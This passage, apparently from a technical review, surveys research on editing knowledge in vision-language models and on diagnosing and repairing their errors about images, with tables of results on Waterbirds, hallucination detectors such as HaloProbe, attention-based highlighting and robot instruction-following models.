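Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA's layers one at a time. Editing either layer 5 or layer 31 made the model give the new name over 99% of the time, but confusion was 45.1% for layer 5 and 99.1% for layer 31. The old identity persisted at rates of 68.8% and 72.3%, respectively. The earlier edit therefore did less damage to what the model knows from text, but was only slightly better at replacing the old identity.

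### The bird or the background?

An edit can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. In the original Waterbirds dataset, from 2020, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier can do well by using only the background, but it makes mistakes when the bird and the background don't match.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to editing. They asked a model whether the bird in a photograph was a water bird or a land bird, collected 500 photographs it got wrong, and corrected the answers one after another. They then tested the edited model on a different photograph of each species. The table compares fine-tuning with LiveEdit, which adjusts activations, and with their own method, VICE.

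| Test photographs | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 83.8% | 93.4% |
| Water bird, water background | 60.9% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| Water bird, land background | 80.6% | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| Land bird, water background | 98.5% | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| Land bird, land background | 94.3% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| All, with the background masked | 87.8% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Fine-tuning did worst on water birds against water, which should be the easiest to recognise. The choice of edits probably explains this. The team edited only photographs the model had got wrong, so 107 of the 125 with water backgrounds showed land birds. A fine-tuned model could have learned that a water background means a land bird, the reverse of the usual association. LiveEdit did worst on land birds against water, which fits the usual association.

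VICE leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores each edit in a memory with a written summary that separates the relevant visual evidence from distractions. When a question arrives, a separate CLIP-based encoder finds the most similar stored edit. If the similarity is at least 0.65, VICE adds that edit and some worked examples to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

VICE's smaller differences between groups are encouraging, but they don't show that the model itself relies on the bird. VICE puts the stored answer in the prompt, so much of the improvement may come from finding a similar bird and copying its label. Its accuracy also fell by 4.4 points when the team masked the background, although masked photographs look unusual and could be harder for that reason alone.

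The main advantage of an external memory is that edits don't accumulate in the weights. On a standard benchmark with LLaVA-1.5, VICE scored 100% on the edited questions, 97% with a related picture and 88% with a reworded question, both after one edit and after 1,000. The similarity threshold can be too low or too high. At 0.50, VICE applied edits to so many unrelated pictures that only 75.0% of answers about them stayed the same. At 0.85, accuracy on related pictures fell to 65.3% because VICE missed many of them.

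### Limiting an edit's reach

Other researchers still change the weights but try to control where an edit applies. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents LDKE, a method that chooses which layers to change for each edit. It applies the logit lens just before and after each MLP block in the second half of the network and picks the blocks that most increase the probability of the desired answer. A trained network then computes the weight changes, and a classifier selects the edited or original weights for each new question.

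On a test with several questions about each picture, 95–97% of LDKE's individual edits succeeded in three models. Answers about unrelated facts in the same picture stayed the same 86.2% of the time in BLIP-2 but only 23.5% in InternVL3.5. After ten successive edits, LDKE's success rate dropped to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues say this happened because they trained the network that computes the changes on the original weights, and it stops working as those weights drift. LiveEdit remained stable through 100 edits in the same comparison.

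Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, examined an existing method for successive edits in LLaVA-1.5. Among edits that worked on the original question, 62.2% applied where they should and nowhere else, 28.6% failed on reworded questions or related pictures, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, and 2.0% had both problems. Their method, ScopeEdit, adds a component shared between image and text only when the evidence from both is similarly strong and points in the same direction. They report a better balance between applying edits to related cases and leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

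### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers disagree about which layers to edit. Basu and colleagues edited an early layer, and Wu and colleagues also favour early layers. Gu and colleagues search only the second half of the network, and Li and colleagues found the strongest responses to edits in deep layers. These results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Editing a late layer can work well for changing the answer but poorly for changing what the model recognises.

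A more basic doubt is whether tracing shows which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al.) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a text-only model. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there using ROME, which also changes one MLP matrix by formula. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

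ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding also held for other editing methods and for measures of rewording and side effects, so the low variation is unlikely to explain all of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing did help by drawing attention to the subject's last token, which is a better place to edit than other tokens.

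A later result is more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success followed almost the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked over a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. These figures compare whole layers, so they are compatible with the GPT-J result. Tracing could identify a generally good layer without helping to choose one for a particular fact.

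The evidence from vision-language models mostly concerns whole layers too. Basu and colleagues found that editing worked best in early layers, where causal tracing effects were strongest, but also worked to some extent in middle or late layers. Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing layers, using questions that logically depended on the edited fact. Accuracy was 70.9% when they edited the last three layers, 75.0% with layers chosen by causal tracing, and 76.3% with layers chosen separately for each edit. The small gain from tracing is hard to interpret without a comparison with fixed middle layers. The method that chooses layers for each edit looks for where the desired answer gains probability, which may not be where the model stores the old fact.

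The same doubt applies to image generators. Two earlier studies located concepts in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and in narrow groups of cross-attention layers, and both used a similar formula to edit the model. Their success shows that edits at those locations can work, but not that those locations are better than others. UCE edits without locating concepts first.

None of these multimodal studies repeats the GPT-J test fact by fact. A useful replication would trace several hundred visual facts, edit each one at several depths, and check whether tracing predicts success better than a fixed layer does. It should score the link from picture to entity separately from the link from entity to fact, because changing the final answer alone is too easy a test. Researchers would also have to choose the corruption carefully, because LLaVA's layers ranked differently when the words were changed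 than when noise was added to the picture.

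## Can internal evidence diagnose and repair errors about images?

A vision-language model's activations can often show roughly where an error about an image began, and repairs based on them can reduce such errors. But these methods usually do only modestly better than simpler ones. Some detectors of invented objects depend mostly on how late a word comes in the caption, which anyone can read from the output.

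Three standards help judge this work: whether the internal evidence revealed a cause that output testing had missed, whether the repair worked on new data, and whether it outperformed retraining or better prompting. None of the cases below clearly meets all three.

### Where an error can start

An error like the one about the six-fingered hand can start when the image encoder misses the evidence, when the language model receives the evidence but does not use it, or when a prior expectation outweighs it.

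The right repair depends on the cause. If the encoder missed the evidence, the fix is a better encoder or a sharper image. If the language model received the evidence but didn't use it, one can strengthen the image information inside the model or move it to other layers, as back-patching does. If an expectation is too strong, one can weaken it, as in the repair of FLUX.1's red stop signs. Each pair of causes requires a different test to tell them apart.

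| Causes to separate | Test | Result for the first cause | Result for the second cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or unused | Train a probe for the detail on the encoder's output and the image tokens | The probe fails | The probe succeeds |
| Missed or outweighed | Keep the words but make the picture blank | The wrong answer changes | The wrong answer stays |
| Unused or outweighed | Keep the picture but remove the words that make the wrong answer likely | The error stays | The error disappears |

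No single test is conclusive. A probe may miss evidence because it is too simple. The blank-picture test can't rule out an encoder problem, because a model without useful evidence also falls back on its expectations, so it makes sense to run the probe first. Veikherman and colleagues' probing study of colours, materials and shapes found that when the model answered wrongly, the evidence for the right answer was usually present inside it.

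Other researchers divide errors differently. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) separates failed recognition from failed access to a fact. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) identifies four failures: failing to find the right object, to extract its attributes, to reason about it, and to resist expectations from language. It blocks attention between parts of the input to see which connections matter. The results for attributes carried over most clearly to LLaVA-1.5-7B, while those for finding objects depended more on the image encoder. A diagnosis made on one model may therefore not hold for another.

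### Detecting invented objects

Object hallucination, the best-studied error of this kind, occurs when a model mentions an object that isn't in the image, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one. Researchers usually measure it with CHAIR, which compares the objects named in a caption with human labels for the image. CHAIR reports the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented.

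An early internal detector used the logit lens. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied it to every image token h at every layer and took the highest probability that any of them gave to the object's name:

internal confidence = max softmax(Uh) for the object

If no patch gives "microwave" a probability above a threshold, the detector classifies the microwave as invented. On one standard measure, this method did 22% better than using the model's output probability in LLaVA and 47% better in InstructBLIP.

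Other detectors use attention, on the theory that a model invents objects when it attends too little to the image. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that position in the caption confounds this relationship. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late, so the two can be correlated even if low attention doesn't cause the errors.

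| | Attention, early words | Attention, late words | Share of objects that come early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Across 5,000 pictures, Zohrabi and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B paid less attention to invented objects than to real ones overall, but more at each of the two caption positions compared. Repetition also matters, because captions mention real objects more often and a first mention gets more attention than later ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

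Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested word position alone as a detector. The ranking score in the table is the percentage of pairs of one real and one invented object that a detector orders correctly (guessing gives 50). To measure dependence on position, they deleted the sentences before an object's name or replaced them with uninformative text, then compared how much each edit changed the detector's score. They also ran the detectors on the original caption paired with a blank grey picture. The last two columns are for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

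| Detector | Average ranking score, six models | Change due to position | Performance with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word position | 79.7 | All | Unchanged |
| Uncertainty about the output word | 71.9 | Not comparable | At or below chance |
| Internal confidence | 76.2 | None | At or below chance |
| Similarity to image tokens and the prompt (GLSim) | 79.5 | 67% | Just above chance |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 81.3 | 93% | Little change |
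| Attention to earlier caption words (PAS) | 81.2 | 98% | Little change |

On average, the best internal detector was only 1.6 points better than predicting from word position. A detector that works almost as well without the picture is also not checking the caption against the picture. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, it mentioned invented objects earlier, and both attention detectors fell to near chance.

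Internal signals are still useful. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the image scored 79.3, compared with 73.9 for word position. In Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim scored 80.2, compared with 72.2 for word position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, a classifier that combined position with seven detectors reached about 89, compared with 83 for position alone. Internal confidence contributed to that gain, but the two attention detectors did not add anything useful.

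Chen and colleagues also used the blank picture to sort hallucinations by cause. If the model still predicted the invented object without the real picture, they attributed the hallucination to language. The internal detectors beat those based on output probabilities only in these cases. The two kinds of detector did about equally well on hallucinations that depended on the picture, where help with perception would be most useful.

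### Removing invented objects

Jiang and colleagues repaired captions by removing an object's direction from the image tokens. If t is the language model's vector for "microwave" and h is an image token with a positive inner product with t, the new token is

h′ = h − α (h·t / ‖t‖²) t

Setting α = 1 removes the component along t. The LLaVA experiments used α = 3.5, which reverses it. Given the invented objects, the method removed 86.0% of them from LLaVA's captions. Applied to real objects, it removed only 6.9%, so wrongly flagging a real object does little harm.

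When the method's own detector chose the objects, the number of invented objects in 500 LLaVA captions fell from 583 to 444, or 24%. The 583 came from beam search, the decoding procedure the method builds on. Ordinary greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word each time, produced 532, and the reduction from that baseline is only 17%. OPERA, which changes how the model chooses words but leaves its image tokens alone, produced 462. The method was a useful demonstration, but its lead over existing alternatives was small even in 2024.

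In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose the repair according to the cause of the error. They found that real and invented objects got similar attention in the middle to late layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so they used the logit lens to read the patches that got the most attention. If none of the readings matched the object's name, they treated the object as invented. They then masked those patches and generated a new caption. In about two-thirds of hallucinations the object disappeared, which suggests that the model had mistaken something in the image for it, such as a round ceramic shape for a bowl. In the rest, the object reappeared and attention moved elsewhere, which suggests that the context caused the error.

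The masking itself repairs the first kind. For the second, they mixed the logit-lens scores of the most attended patch into the model's output scores to give the picture more weight. The share of LLaVA captions with an invented object fell from 49.8% to 26.8%, compared with 29.8% for PAI, which amplifies attention to the image. In Qwen2-VL-7B the margin over PAI was smaller, 24.0% against 24.7%. On AMBER, a separate set of pictures, the share of LLaVA's responses with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, and the captions covered as many real objects as before.

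This repair worked on new data, and the masking test suggests causes that a list of wrong captions would not reveal. But any change to a picture can alter its caption, so that test needs a control that masks the same number of random patches. The researchers' detector beat an attention-based one, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.79 against 0.68, but they did not compare it with word position.

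Zohrabi and colleagues got larger reductions without changing anything inside the model. One classifier estimates the probability f that an object is real, using training data balanced so that position and repetition give no clue by themselves. A second estimates it as g from position and repetition alone. HaloProbe combines them:

p = fg / [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

With f = 0.6, an object early in the caption (g = 0.9) gets a probability of 0.93, and one late in the caption (g = 0.5) gets 0.60. GPT-5 then deletes the objects that HaloProbe marks as invented and corrects the grammar.

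In LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, the repair lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 51.6% to 17.6%. The best method that intervened on the model's internals reached 25.0%, although that figure comes from the method's own paper and a different sample of images. The repair also lowered the share in newer models, from 24.8% to 12.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% in InternVL3.5.

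Most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from detailed internal evidence. The LLaVA figure was 17.6% with all the evidence, slightly worse at 20.0% without the attention of individual heads, and 37.4% without position and repetition. A natural baseline would be showing GPT-5 the picture and asking it to correct the caption. If that worked as well, developers who could afford the extra call would have little reason to build a probe for this purpose.

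### Attention to the right place, wrong answer

Attention maps are a popular way to diagnose errors because they seem to show where the model looked. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these maps with image regions that people had marked as containing the evidence for an answer. In the deeper layers, the marked regions got more attention than the rest of the image even when the model's answer was wrong.

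Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested a related assumption, that sharply focused attention means a reliable answer. Across three models and 3,090 examples, how scattered the attention was had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness. Yet masking the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The models evidently need attention to collect information, but its shape indicates almost nothing about whether they used that information correctly.

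Activations were much more informative than attention. On yes/no questions about objects, a linear probe on a single layer correctly ranked more than 95% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in two of the three models. A classifier using attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA correctly ranked about 73%. Sampling ten answers and checking how many agree was the best predictor that needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten times as much computing. A probe is therefore attractive for monitoring that uses little computing, although it doesn't explain why an answer is wrong.

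Liu and colleagues turned their finding into a repair. They used about 100 annotated examples to find the layers whose attention best located the evidence. For a new question, they average those layers' attention into a mask, smooth it, and darken the rest of the picture. If e is the mask's value at a pixel, they multiply the pixel by

0.5 + 0.5e

and ask the question again. On four tests, mostly about reading text in documents and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models.

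Telling the models to pay attention to the visual evidence raised their scores by only 0.1 points. Prompting them to extract detailed information from the picture before answering raised scores by 3.6 points. Highlighting therefore beat the better prompt by about 2 points, compared with nearly 6 for the simpler one.

For four of the eight models, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 in two sizes each, the highlights came from the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT was one of these, so its 11.1-point gain, the largest of all, can't show that it had located the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained 5.5 points on average, so the main result holds without the borrowed highlights. "Seeing" is still too strong a word, because attention to a line of small print shows where the model took information from, but that information may have been too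 blurred to read.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked which stage improves when a model learns by trial and error. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning in four simulated environments, including a frozen lake with holes to avoid and a box-pushing puzzle. Its success rate on the lake rose from 15.6% to 78.1%. The model also improved by up to about 11 points on plain questions about the pictures, such as how many holes there were. Training on expert demonstrations did not improve those answers.

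The researchers trained new probes at 11 points during the model's training to predict the number of holes. On the encoder's output, probe accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%. In the middle of the language model, it rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. Attention to image tokens also increased, by only about 5%.

These results don't fully support the title. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, yet even before training, the probe in the language model was more accurate than the encoder probe (80.6% against less than 69%). The encoder's output must therefore have contained information that the encoder probe could not extract, so unchanged accuracy on that probe is weak evidence that perception stayed the same. The results do show that the counts became easier to read inside the language model.

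To test whether attention contributes to the gain, Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the second half of the untrained model's layers. This raised accuracy on the questions by 5.0 points for the lake and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other environments. Adding it to the scores of text tokens instead lowered accuracy on the lake by 5.6 points. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the constant raised accuracy on the lake questions from 42.2% to 53.3%, close to the 51.9% reached with reinforcement learning.

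That is a rare case where an internal repair that takes little compute matches retraining, and outputs alone would not have shown that attention needed changing. But the repair matched retraining on only one kind of question in one environment. Counting holes correctly is also only part of crossing the lake, and the researchers leave open whether the added attention would help a model complete the task.

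### Background shortcuts in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues used their TextSpan labels to find the attention heads in CLIP that encode places and backgrounds, then removed those heads' contributions so that CLIP would not classify birds by their background. On the Waterbirds photographs, this raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from about 48% to about 73% without retraining.

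The dataset was built to expose the problem, so testing the outputs had already revealed it. The internal evidence showed which components to remove. A strength of the method is that its labels came from general descriptions of many kinds of image, so it did not have to learn from the birds it was tested on.

The side effects of removing these heads depend on the task. Sorting photographs by location requires the information they provide, and some objects are hard to recognise without their surroundings. A head can also have several functions, so removing it may affect more than the one it is labelled with.

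The gain over unmodified CLIP also doesn't show that removing heads is the best repair. One could instead retrain only a final classifier on a few photographs that mix birds and backgrounds evenly, or write captions that name the background separately, such as "a land bird in front of water". Removing heads would be most useful when no labelled photographs are available for retraining.

### Instructions to robots

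*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examines π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks, such as moving objects around a table, and changed the instruction in five ways. They used synonyms, used more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" to "right"), named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the instruction.

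They then estimated how much each layer's response to the change affected the predicted movement and checked selected layers with activation patching. Reversing directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, the effect was almost the same as that of using a synonym, which suggests the model was not checking whether the object was there.

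Reversing directions had a large effect on GR00T's movement but barely changed its overall pattern of activations. A cruder internal test, such as a monitor that looks for unusual activations, might miss that "left" had become "right".

A fast gradient-based estimate agreed closely with actual patching in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign at several layers. A researcher who used only the estimate could have drawn the wrong conclusion about where π0.5 processes directions.

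These results do not show whether the models follow instructions correctly. The researchers scored every prediction against the original demonstration, so a model that correctly went right when the instruction changed from "left" to "right" would score worse than one that ignored the change. Their tasks may also understate the importance of language, because the correct action is often clear from the scene. They used only recorded data and did not attempt a repair. Testing whether the models understand directions would require running the robot with the reversed instruction and comparing its movement with a demonstration of the reversed task.
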